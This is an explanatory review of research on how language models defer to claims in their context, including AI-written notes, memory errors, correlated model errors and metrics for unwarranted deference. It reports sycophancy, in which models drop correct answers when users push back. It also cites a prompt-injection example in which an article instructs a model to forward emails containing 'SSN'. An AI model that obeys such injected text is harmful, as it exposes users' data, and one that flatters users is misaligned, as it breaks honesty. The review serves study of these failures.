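# How far language models defer to claims in their context that other AI systems wrote

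## What is context contamination, and when is believing the context a mistake?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. It can draw on two sources for an answer. Its *parametric knowledge* is what it can answer from training alone, named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its *context* is all the text it receives when it answers: instructions, the user's messages, documents, the output of programs, and its own earlier replies.

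People used to write most of the text in a model's context. Other models, and earlier runs of the same model, now write a growing share of it, and some of what they write is wrong. *Context contamination* means that false or unsupported claims enter a model's context and affect its answers. This can happen without an attacker, for example when one model misreads a file and records the error in a note that a second model takes as fact. A model *defers* to a claim when it moves its answer, or its confidence in the answer, towards that claim. Users usually want models to defer, so it takes some work to define when deference goes too far.

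### How a context comes together

Chat models read a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds an application on the model, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages contain the model's own replies. Tool messages contain a program's output and arrive in a loop. For example, the model writes a search request, the application runs the search and adds the result to the list, and the model reads the list again and continues.

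These roles are a loose guide to authorship, and none of the five identifies text as written by an AI. The user role also holds any other data that someone wants to give the model, so a user message can contain a pasted report alongside the user's own words. Developers may insert assistant messages that the model never produced. A tool message may contain a calculator's output or a web page that another model wrote.

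### How AI-written claims get in

The most direct source of contamination is the conversation itself, because the model rereads its earlier replies at every turn, including any mistakes. In long tasks the full history may no longer fit, so the model works from summaries that it or another model has written. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes what can go wrong, using a run in which the model played the original Pokémon game. The model became fixated on tea, an item found only in remakes of the game, where the player must bring it to a thirsty guard. The report traces such fixations to goals the model had set itself and to guidance from a second instance of Gemini. In bad cases, misinformation about the state of the game had spread through both the goals and the summary, and could take a very long time to undo. Google calls this "context poisoning", although nobody had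 planted the misinformation deliberately.

Memory systems carry claims from one conversation to the next by extracting facts from dialogue, updating old notes, and later putting the relevant ones into the context. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested these operations separately on long constructed dialogues and found that existing systems make errors during extraction and updating, then pass them on to later answers. In one example, a user says they have recently become fascinated by parrots and are rethinking an old dislike of them, but the system records that the user dislikes parrots. In another, the assistant recalls the support of the user's friends Linda and Mark, and the user's reply names Linda and Joseph. The system stores the assistant's mistaken "Mark" instead of the user's "Joseph".

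Agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) tend not to question a note once it is in their memory. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) treats this as a distinct failure, in which the agent assumes that its memory is accurate and never validates it. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had linked doubling to the word "Tuesday". The agent doubled its result on a new arithmetic problem and answered 122, even though it had recognised in the same reply that the correct answer was 61. This is one illustrative case, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

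A note can also come to seem more authoritative as it passes from one context to another. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, imagines an agent that infers from an incomplete conversation that a customer has the enterprise plan, then saves this conclusion without checking it. When an agent looks up the customer in a new session four days later, the store returns the note as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp. The note now looks like the result of a database lookup, although nobody has learned anything new about the customer. Bronder uses this example to motivate experiments and does not present it as a finding. The same problem arises when one agent hands its work to another, or when a search returns pages that models wrote.

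### Attacks, orders and beliefs

An attacker can use every one of these routes. The best-known method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model will read. One example in the *Model Spec* is an article on productivity that ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the matches. Such text can be recognisable because the user had no reason to want what it requests. An honest error, such as a memory note that says "Mark" instead of "Joseph", contains no instruction and looks just like a correct note, so a filter for suspicious instructions will pass both. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) judge that most of the risk organisations currently face from such systems comes from unreliable models rather than deceptive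 ones.

Developers have written fairly clear rules about instructions. OpenAI gives assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text no authority by default, so a command inside them counts as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule for what it calls conversational inputs, which include tool results, documents, search results and the reports that subagents return to the model that assigned their work.

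These rules cover whom a model should obey, but not what it should believe. A tool message may be the best available evidence of today's exchange rate even though it has no authority to give instructions, and a user who is entitled to set the task may be wrong about the date of a battle. Anthropic asks the model to use judgement about what to believe. It might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how far a given claim should change a given answer.

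("Belief" is shorthand in all of this. Experiments observe answers and sometimes probabilities, and Bronder warns that when a model repeats a planted answer, this is no direct evidence of what it believes.)

### Why a rate of deference settles nothing

A model that ignored its context would be of little use, because its training data stops at some date and doesn't include the user's calendar or the company's price list. When the context disagrees with what the model learned in training, the context is often newer, more specific, or both.

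Deferring to the context can also cause errors. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that in one test GPT-5.5 followed the context 94.6% of the time even on facts it knew with high certainty. The paper predicts that a fluent document crediting the film *Interstellar* to Brian Singer would almost certainly override what the model knows about Christopher Nolan. It also notes that following the context almost uniformly makes a model easy to correct but leaves it open to fluent misinformation. This behavior depends partly on the prompt. Gemini followed the context only 11.8% of the time when the prompt directed it to its own knowledge.

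A high rate of following the context may be good or bad, depending on what the context contains. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured the two cases separately in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They gave multiple-choice questions to 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, first alone and then with an assertion from a user or a document. When a model had been wrong alone and the assertion was correct, it adopted the assertion 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the source. When it had been right and the assertion was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. The researchers describe most of these models as "impressionable".

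Deferring to a source is therefore a mistake only when the model gives its claims more weight than they deserve. How much weight they deserve depends on how often the source is right and whether it adds to the information the model already has.

### How much deference a source warrants

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer is A and not B. An adviser who is right 70% of the time on such questions says B. If the truth is A, this adviser says B 30% of the time, and if the truth is B, 70% of the time. The model should multiply its odds on A by the ratio of those two figures:

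$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 1.71$$

Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a probability of about 63%, so the model should still answer A, but with less confidence than before. Switching to B would be unwarranted deference, while staying at 80% would ignore the evidence that the adviser's answer provides. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time, confidence in A would have dropped to 31%, and the model should have switched. With a single adviser, the model should switch when the adviser's reliability exceeds the model's initial confidence.

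Now let three advisers say B, each right 70% of the time and each making mistakes independently of the others. The factor applies three times:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^3 \approx 0.31$$

Confidence in A falls to about 24%, and the model should switch. (Two such advisers would have been enough, at 42%.)

Suppose instead that the three advisers are copies of one model and make identical errors. If the first copy says B, the other two will also say B whichever answer is true, so their votes add no evidence. The three copies count as one adviser, so confidence in A stays at 63% and the model should keep its answer. Yet the context may look the same in both cases, with three messages saying B.

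The same applies when the context agrees with the model. If the model is 80% confident in A, an independent adviser who also says A should raise its confidence to about 90%, but rereading a guess the model itself saved last week should not raise it at all. In the enterprise plan case, a model that grows more confident after rereading its own note has deferred too much, even though its answer doesn't change.

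The calculation assumes that the model is right on 80% of the questions where it is 80% confident. It also assumes that the 70% holds for the question at hand and that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. A model in use seldom has the information to tell whether these assumptions hold, and researchers who want to score its deference have to estimate this from outside.

### How independent AI advisers are

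Human advisers are often partly independent of one another, as two doctors usually are because they have had different teachers and patients. Language models tend to be less independent because they train on overlapping text, many share an architecture, and an operator can run a thousand copies of one model. Agents built on similar models can therefore go wrong on the same inputs, a failure that Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse."

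Since 2025, several groups have measured how often language models make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at how often two models pick the same wrong option when both miss a multiple-choice question. The average was 60% among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where picking wrong options at random would give 33%. It was 42% among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where random picking would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even across companies and architectures, so models may be becoming less independent sources as their accuracy improves.

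Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put the loss in terms of votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the right answer. For *k* judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

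The measured φ was 0.39, which means the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. Simulated panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets.

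Some questions are hard for everybody, so judges could make the same errors without being otherwise alike. Kohli tested this by grouping items according to how much the human annotators disagreed. On the main dataset, difficulty accounted for 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer grouping. A more serious problem for the study is that many of its items are ambiguous, so an "error" may be a defensible reading. But on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.7 votes.

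A correlation of 0.39 is enough to change the decision in the example of the three advisers. In the simplest kind of partial dependence, the three give one common answer 39% of the time and answer independently otherwise. Three votes for B then leave the model about 53% sure of A, which only slightly favors keeping its answer, whereas it should switch if the advisers are fully independent. Switching is the better choice only when the correlation is below about 0.32.

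Language models may all fail together more often than pairwise correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average pairwise correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 in a pool of 15 recent models, and proved that such averages don't determine how often every model fails at once. In a larger pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, every model missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

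Models that get the same question wrong often give the same wrong answer, which makes the error look corroborated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

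One might hope to restore independence by asking a model from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 open models that judged fixed claims in pairs. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both members of a pair accept. Suppose the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Write σ for the standard deviation of a model's errors, which is the square root of p(1 − p). Then

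$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both would accept a false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and 5% of the time if their errors overlapped completely. At a correlation of 0.25, the average for the models' written verdicts, the formula gives about 2.1%, about four times the rate for independent errors.

When Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. About half of the false agreement comes from errors that each model makes on its own, which pairing models from different makers doesn't reduce. Kohli found much the same among commercial models, where the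 three most correlated pairs of judges all combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair.

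## How can unwarranted deference be measured?

Researchers measure deference by asking a model the same question with and without the outside claim. They then check whether the final answer matches the claim, whether the answer changed, or how far its probability moved. Most of these measures don't account for how reliable the source is, so they can show that a model deferred but not that it deferred too much.

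### Matching the claim

The simplest measure is conformity, the share of final answers that match the claim. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, put yes/no questions to four models and added a line saying that a group of friends, experts or other LLMs had all given a certain answer. They also reported *harmful conformity*, which is the same share among trials where the group was wrong. With *y* for the final answer, *c* for the claim and *t* for the truth,

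$$\text{conformity} = P(y = c), \qquad \text{harmful conformity} = P(y = c \mid c \neq t)$$

Neither formula takes account of what the model would have answered alone. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that errs on 38% of such questions will match a wrong claim 38% of the time even if it ignores the claim completely. One of the four models did have an error rate of 38% on a set of moral judgements. The remedy is to subtract the no-claim baseline, where *y*₀ is the answer the model gives alone:

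$$\text{excess} = P(y = c \mid c \neq t) - P(y_0 = c \mid c \neq t)$$

On the reading-comprehension questions, the models erred 10% to 12% of the time when they answered alone. They gave the wrong answer 16.0% of the time when it was attributed to nine other LLMs, and 36.5% of the time when it was attributed to nine experts. Subtracting the baseline error rate leaves roughly 5 and 25 points. The gap between the two labels stays the same, but the experts' influence now looks about five times as strong as the LLMs', compared with a little over twice as strong in the raw rates.

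When a question has more than two options, the baseline should include only errors that match the claimed answer. If the experimenter picks one of three wrong options at random, a model that errs 20% of the time will choose that option by chance on about 7% of questions.

### Counting the changes

A second group of measures follows each answer from before the claim to after it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, define the harmful revision rate as the share of right answers that become wrong, and the beneficial revision rate as the share of wrong answers that become right:

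$$\text{harmful} = P(y \neq t \mid y_0 = t), \qquad \text{beneficial} = P(y = t \mid y_0 \neq t)$$

This removes the errors a model made from the start, but not the changes it would have made without the claim. When six simulated peers all said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, from 7% for one model to 44% for another. The models always chose their most probable output, so random sampling can't explain these changes. To estimate a claim's effect fairly, researchers have to subtract the changes models make when they are asked a second time without the claim.

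The two rates are also measured on different questions. Harmful revisions can only happen on questions the model got right at first, which tend to be easier, as Qu and colleagues point out. Neither rate includes changes from one wrong answer to another, although these can lead several models to the same mistake.

Li and colleagues use two rates that track the claimed answer itself. The *parametric adherence rate* (PAR) is how often a model keeps its own answer, and the *source deference rate* (SDR) is how often it adopts the source's. A plus sign marks the version in which the model does the right thing:

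$$\text{PAR}^+ = P(y = y_0 \mid y_0 = t,\ c \neq t), \qquad \text{SDR}^+ = P(y = c \mid y_0 \neq t,\ c = t)$$

Researchers who study how people use AI advice sort cases the same way but name the categories differently, as in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

| First answer | Claim | Final answer | Studies of models | Studies of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | PAR⁺ | Correct self-reliance |
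| Right | Wrong | The claim | SDR⁻ | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | The claim | SDR⁺ | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | PAR⁻ | Incorrect self-reliance |

PAR⁺ and SDR⁻ may not add up to 100%, because a model can drop its right answer and pick an option that nobody proposed. Such cases count toward the harmful revision rate but not toward SDR⁻. All of these rates also exclude trials where the claim agrees with the model's first answer, because the final answer can't show whether the claim had any influence. They would therefore miss the agent that rereads its own guess and grows more confident.

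A deeper problem is that these rates rely on hindsight. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a common definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, but often nobody can tell at the time. In the earlier example of an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the model should switch, yet about 31% of such switches would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Those switches would count as harmful revisions even though the deference was warranted.

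### When listening pays

The revision rates become more useful once they are combined with the adviser's reliability. Suppose a model is right on *a* = 80% of questions. It abandons a right answer *h* = 30% of the time when the adviser gives a wrong one, and when it was wrong it adopts the adviser's right answer *b* = 60% of the time. If the adviser is right with probability *r*, the model loses *a*(1 − *r*)*h* of its answers and gains (1 − *a*)*rb*. Listening pays when the gain is larger:

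$$r > \frac{ah}{ah + (1-a)b} = \frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.12} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, then sees answers from an adviser that is right 70% of the time. The adviser contradicts 240 of the model's right answers, and the model abandons 72 of those. The adviser also supplies the right answer to 140 of the 200 questions the model missed, and the model adopts 84 of these corrections. Accuracy rises from 80% to 81.2%. If the adviser is right 60% of the time and the model defers at the same rates, it loses 96 right answers and gains 72, so accuracy falls to 77.6%.

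An adviser less accurate than the model can still help because this model is twice as likely to accept a correction when it is wrong as to give up its answer when it is right. A model that gave way to every contradiction would have *h* = *b* = 1, and by the formula, only an adviser more accurate than the model could then help.

The same condition in terms of odds is

$$\frac{r}{1-r} > \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{h}{b}$$

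*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of people taking advice from LLMs, calls the ratio *b*/*h* the "appropriate reliance ratio" and uses it as a score in its own right. In the example, the ratio is 2. But whether a model benefits from advice also depends on its own accuracy. With the same *h* and *b*, a model that is right 60% of the time gains from any adviser who is right more than 43% of the time, while a model that is right 95% of the time needs one who is right more than 90% of the time. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in experiments, where identical evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones.

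The calculation assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli measured among nine AI judges, the adviser who is right 70% of the time contradicts only about 169 of the model's right answers, but corrects only about 69 of the wrong ones. The model then loses 51 right answers and gains 41, so the small benefit becomes a small loss, and the break-even point rises from 67% to about 72%.

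A second assumption is that a correct adviser never causes a model to abandon a right answer. This seems unlikely for models that change a quarter of their answers when their peers merely express doubt. The rates *h* and *b* also have to come from tests with similar advisers, since a model may resist one adviser more than another.

### How far the answer moves

Counting answers is crude in another way, because a model that drops from 99% to 55% confidence has kept its answer. A finer measure is the shift in the log-odds of the claimed answer, where *p*₀ is its probability before the claim and *p*₁ its probability afterwards:

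$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A shift of 1 takes an answer from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. These look like very different changes in percentage points, but the evidence needed to justify them is equally strong. Bayes' rule therefore prescribes the same shift whatever the model believed beforehand. If a question has *K* options and the source's errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, the warranted shift is

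$$\Delta_{\text{Bayes}} = \log\frac{(K-1)\,r}{1-r}$$

For a source that is right 70% of the time, the warranted shift is 0.85 with two options and 1.95 with four. It is zero when the source does no better than chance. The observed shift minus the warranted shift is the most direct measure of unwarranted deference, provided the source is independent of the model.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, applied this benchmark to small open models on four-option questions. They estimated each probability by sampling up to 500 complete responses and counting how many chose the suggested answer. A count of 0 or 500 would make the log-odds infinite, so they added half a response to each side. With *k* choices of the answer among *n* responses, the estimate is

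$$\log\frac{k + \tfrac12}{n - k + \tfrac12}$$

Because of the correction, the estimate can't exceed about 6.9 with 500 responses, so a claim that supports an answer the model already gives nearly every time will seem to have little effect. The method can still reveal things that answer counts would miss. The two models in the reliability test moved towards the suggested answer even when they were told in the prompt that the source was right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance.

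A cheaper method is to read the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. Not every company provides these, and Bajaj and Tiganj could obtain them for only one of their four models. The probabilities may also be badly calibrated. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues first rescaled the probabilities from Google's Gemma 3 12B so that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. They then told the model what "another LLM" of a stated accuracy had answered, and divided the observed change in confidence by the change Bayes' rule prescribes.

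This *overweighting ratio* averaged 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.10 for supporting advice. At 2.58, confidence that should fall from 80% to 63%, as in the earlier example, would instead fall to about 37%, and the model would switch its answer. The benchmark treats the adviser as independent, but according to the prompt, both models had trained on exactly the same dataset, so the stated accuracy alone doesn't fully determine how much the advice was worth.

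Li and colleagues use two further measures of movement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the probabilities over all answers change after a claim, but not whether the change was for the better. They therefore pair it with the change in the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, $\log_2 (p_0/p_1)$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of that answer before and after the claim. If the probability falls from 80% to 10%, the change is 3 bits.

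Free-text replies have no fixed options to count, so *Pander Score* (2026) estimates how strongly a reply supports a proposition. The estimate is the price that a risk-neutral speaker who gave the reply would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true. The score is the rate at which this price rises with the confidence the user expresses in the proposition. The price depends on someone's reading of the reply, and a positive score is not always a fault, since a user's confidence can be evidence that the proposition is true.

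### Separating several sources with a regression

When a user and a document both make claims, simple rates can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct final answer from several factors at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_P P + \delta_U U + \beta_U U U^{+} + \delta_D D + \beta_D D D^{+}$$

Here *p* is the probability of a correct final answer, and *P* is 1 if the model was right on its own. *U* is 1 if the user makes a claim, and *U*⁺ is 1 if that claim is correct. *D* and *D*⁺ are the same for the document. The user's *odds ratio* is $e^{\delta_U + \beta_U}$, the factor by which a correct claim from the user multiplies the odds of a correct answer. The document's is $e^{\delta_D + \beta_D}$. Dividing the user's odds ratio by the document's gives a number below 1 when documents have more influence.

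Odds ratios are easy to misread. A ratio of 12 raises a 50% chance of being right to 92%, but a 90% chance only to 99%. The published ratio is also an incomplete measure of deference because it doesn't on its own include the effect of a *wrong* claim from the user, $e^{\delta_U}$. Two models could gain the same accuracy from a user's correct claims but lose very different amounts from false ones, so the ratio should be reported with PAR⁺.

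### Weight on numerical advice

Numerical estimates can move part of the way towards a claim. Psychologists measure this with the *weight of advice*, which Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, define as

$$w = \frac{B - A}{R - A}$$

where *A* is the first estimate, *R* the recommendation and *B* the final estimate. Someone who first says 100, hears 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. If both parties' errors are independent and centred on the truth, the best weight is the variance of one's own errors divided by the sum of the two variances. An equally accurate adviser deserves 0.5, and one whose errors are typically twice as large deserves 0.2.

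An average weight can mislead because, as Love and colleagues explain, a mean of 0.3 may come from someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it entirely the other 30%. The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives values outside the range from 0 to 1 when the final estimate moves away from the advice or overshoots it. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of patients with schizophrenia, excluded the 2.33% of answers that were identical to the advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* removed 2% of trials for the same reason and about 3% because the final estimate lay outside the range from the first estimate to the advice.

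With two advisers and no first estimate, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, used the distances from the final prediction *F* to the two pieces of advice:

$$w_1 = \frac{|R_2 - F|}{|R_1 - F| + |R_2 - F|}$$

If a human predicts 40, an algorithm predicts 60 and the model answers 55, the weight on the human's prediction is 0.25. But an answer of 70, which lies beyond both predictions, also gives 0.25. The formula also leaves no room for the model's own opinion. It does have an advantage over asking the model how much it trusts each adviser. When both predictions had large errors, GPT-4 gave human predictions slightly less weight than unlabelled ones, but its stated trust showed no significant difference.

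### What a clean test needs

If the sources in a test differ in more than their names, no formula can correct the result. Guo and colleagues kept the wording "thinks the answer is (X)" and changed only whether a professor, a friend or a dog thought so. Li and colleagues' templates nearly meet this standard, but one pair uses "The answer is bank, I assume" for the user and "The answer is bank, documents say" for the document. Only the user's version is hedged, so any preference for documents might partly be a preference for confident wording.

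The experimenter must also decide how often the claims are true. Bajaj and Tiganj gave each claim a 50% chance of being right, so on their yes/no questions the claims carried no information on average. With four options, a claim that is right half the time is good evidence and should triple the odds of the claimed answer. A model that loses accuracy in such a test could still gain from listening to a more reliable adviser. The model in the break-even example would drop to 74% accuracy with an adviser who is right half the time, but rise to 88.4% with one who is right 90% of the time.

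Even if a test chooses claims at random, a label such as "expert" still gives the model a reason to trust the source. Experts are usually right more often than other people, so a model that follows them more closely may be applying a sensible expectation without being told that it is false in the test. Bajaj and Tiganj accept that they measured how sensitive models are to a source's description, not how well they learn its reliability. To test whether deference is warranted, researchers have to state the source's reliability in the prompt or let the model observe it there.

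*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses puzzles with two possible answers and cues that fix how probable each one is. A source then asserts the less probable answer and states its own reliability. A source that is right 75% of the time should overturn an answer that is 70% probable but not one that is 80% probable, so a model can't pass by considering only the source's stated reliability. A source that is right 50% of the time should never change the model's answer. Other items set reliability against prestige, such as a senior expert with an audited accuracy of 50% and an anonymous commenter with 90%.

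A test should also let the model decline to answer. In Bronder's experiments, Claude Opus 5 could name one of three colour codes or abstain. When its context contained no claim about the item, it abstained in all 36 trials, so the wrong answers in the other conditions came from the planted claims rather than from guessing. Trials with true claims check whether the model simply favours one colour. It chose the code in a true tool result in 11 of 12 trials, so it was following the record. But it had no reason to doubt any record, and Bronder notes that adopting a false one could be competent compliance with the task. A test of misplaced deference should therefore use questions the model knows something about.

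When two sources appear together, each should come first equally often, because models may favour a source because of its position. Bronder could not reverse the order, since Anthropic's message format requires a tool result to precede ordinary text in the same turn. The competing texts should also be equally prominent. His tool results at first seemed much more persuasive than an earlier assertion by the assistant, but the advantage disappeared when he compared them with plain text that the user had announced in advance. The model then adopted the false code 57 times out of 60 from the tool result and 60 out of 60 from the text. Because both rates were at or near 100%, the test had little room to show a difference.

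Some less obvious choices can make two studies hard to compare:

- **The wrong answer.** Qu and colleagues drew it at random, whereas Li and colleagues used the wrong option the model itself found most plausible. Kawada and Kellis found that models are more easily persuaded of answers they already consider likely.
- **The first answer.** Gemma 3 12B changed its mind after opposing advice 85% of the time when Kumaran and colleagues hid its first answer, and 39% when they showed it.
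- **The date.** The rate at which Claude adopted false tool results fell from 14 out of 24 to 7 out of 24 between two runs four days apart.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests each of the four most relevant source labels (user, document, human expert and AI) at different levels of actual reliability. Such an experiment could use two-option questions and make each source 50%, 70% or 90% reliable in different runs, so that the AI is sometimes the best source and sometimes no better than chance. The wording of the claims would stay the same throughout. In half the runs, the prompt would state the source's reliability. In the other half, the model would see the source's earlier answers alongside the correct ones. Controls would include asking the question alone, asking it again without a claim, and presenting the same claim without a source.

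For each label *s*, the analysis would fit a line to the shifts in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \alpha_s + \beta_s \log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A model that weighed independent sources correctly would have α = 0 and β = 1 for every label. If α were higher for experts than for AIs, the model would be favouring experts more than their record warrants. If β were close to zero, it would hardly be using reliability. The results of Guo and colleagues suggest slopes of about 0.25 for one model and 0.07 for the other. Between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, the warranted shift rises by 5.89, but the observed shift rose by only 1.46 in the first model and 0.40 in the second.

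The AI condition would also need to be split between a different model and a copy of the model under test. Both should supply answers they really gave, including their mistakes, because invented errors would lack the correlation that real ones can have with the tested model's own errors. The benchmark would then have to change from the source's overall accuracy to how often the source is right when it contradicts the tested model.

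One obstacle is the cost of sampling enough responses. Testing twelve combinations of label and reliability on 200 questions each, with 200 responses per question, requires 480,000 responses per model, before adding the controls and the two ways of conveying reliability. Guo and colleagues used only models with two to four billion parameters because sampling on this scale from much larger ones was too expensive.

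## Do models give more weight to users or to documents?

For several years, researchers studied deference to users and deference to documents in separate experiments. Research on users concerned *sycophancy*, agreeing with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models a generated biography of the user and measured whether the models' answers moved towards that user's views. Other researchers challenged answers the model had already given. Philippe Laban and colleagues found that ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when asked only "are you sure?", according to a summary in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

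Research on documents has tested how models respond when a text in the context contradicts what they learned in training. *MillStone* (2025) describes ConflictBank, a collection of 533,000 claims with evidence based on the database Wikidata. In tests with ConflictBank, models readily accepted outside evidence and preferred evidence that fitted what they had already learned. Larger models favoured whichever evidence came last.

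Neither kind of experiment could show whose claim has more influence when a user and a document both make one.

### A direct comparison

Li and colleagues tested claims from users and documents in the same experiment. They gave each of 27 models 1,221 commonsense questions and 1,319 school mathematics problems, each in 13 versions. One version had no outside claim, and four had a single claim, right or wrong, from a user or a document. The other eight had one claim from a user and one from a document, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders.

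A "document" in these prompts is only a phrase such as "documents say" inside the user's message. The experiment therefore tests only the label, whereas Bronder's tested the channel through which real documents arrive.

Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 model-dataset pairs. The ratio of user influence to document influence averaged 0.895, where 1 means equal influence, so the preference for documents was mild on average. The ratio ranged from 0.43 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in its reasoning mode to 1.55 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, both on the commonsense questions.

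Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made models give more weight to documents relative to users. The average ratio fell from 1.19 in the base Llama models, which favoured users, to 0.85 in the assistant versions, which favoured documents. For Qwen3, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour authoritative sources, but they didn't test this explanation.

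Qwen3 also favoured documents more when it reasoned before answering, with a ratio of 0.80 compared with 0.89 without reasoning. In the published results for individual models, the whole difference came from the commonsense questions, where the six reasoning models averaged 0.58, compared with 1.01 on mathematics. They could solve 84% to 99% of the mathematics problems alone, which probably left little for either source to influence.

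The difference between the sources was larger for wrong claims, whose effect these ratios leave out. In one comparison, models kept a right answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it, but only 31% when a document did. They adopted correct claims about equally often, 87% from users and 90% from documents.

Whether this extra deference to documents is worthwhile depends on how reliable the documents are. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on its own. Compared with how it treats users, it gives up another 10% of its right answers when a document is wrong, and accepts another 3% of corrections when a document is right. By the break-even formula from the previous section, this trade pays only if documents are right more than

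$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.10}{0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.03} \approx 93\%$$

of the time. (Rounding in the published rates makes this anywhere from about 90% to 96%.) A curated reference work may meet that standard, but a page from an open web search may not.

### Wording and order

The preference for documents nearly disappeared when the claims sounded natural. Half of the prompts used blunt sentences such as "The answer is bank, documents say." For the other half, GPT-4o wrote the claim into a sentence about the question, such as one saying that a revolving door serves as a security measure at a bank "according to recent findings" or "from what I recall". The ratio rose from 0.85 with the blunt sentences to 0.97 with the natural ones on commonsense questions, and from 0.84 to 0.99 on mathematics. The models also relied less on their own knowledge when the claims were natural.

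The hedging in the blunt user claims might explain part of the original gap on commonsense questions. But the mathematics claims mostly used firmer verbs, such as "calculate" and "determine", and the gap there was just as large. Li and colleagues think that a fluent, relevant sentence is more persuasive and makes the label less noticeable.

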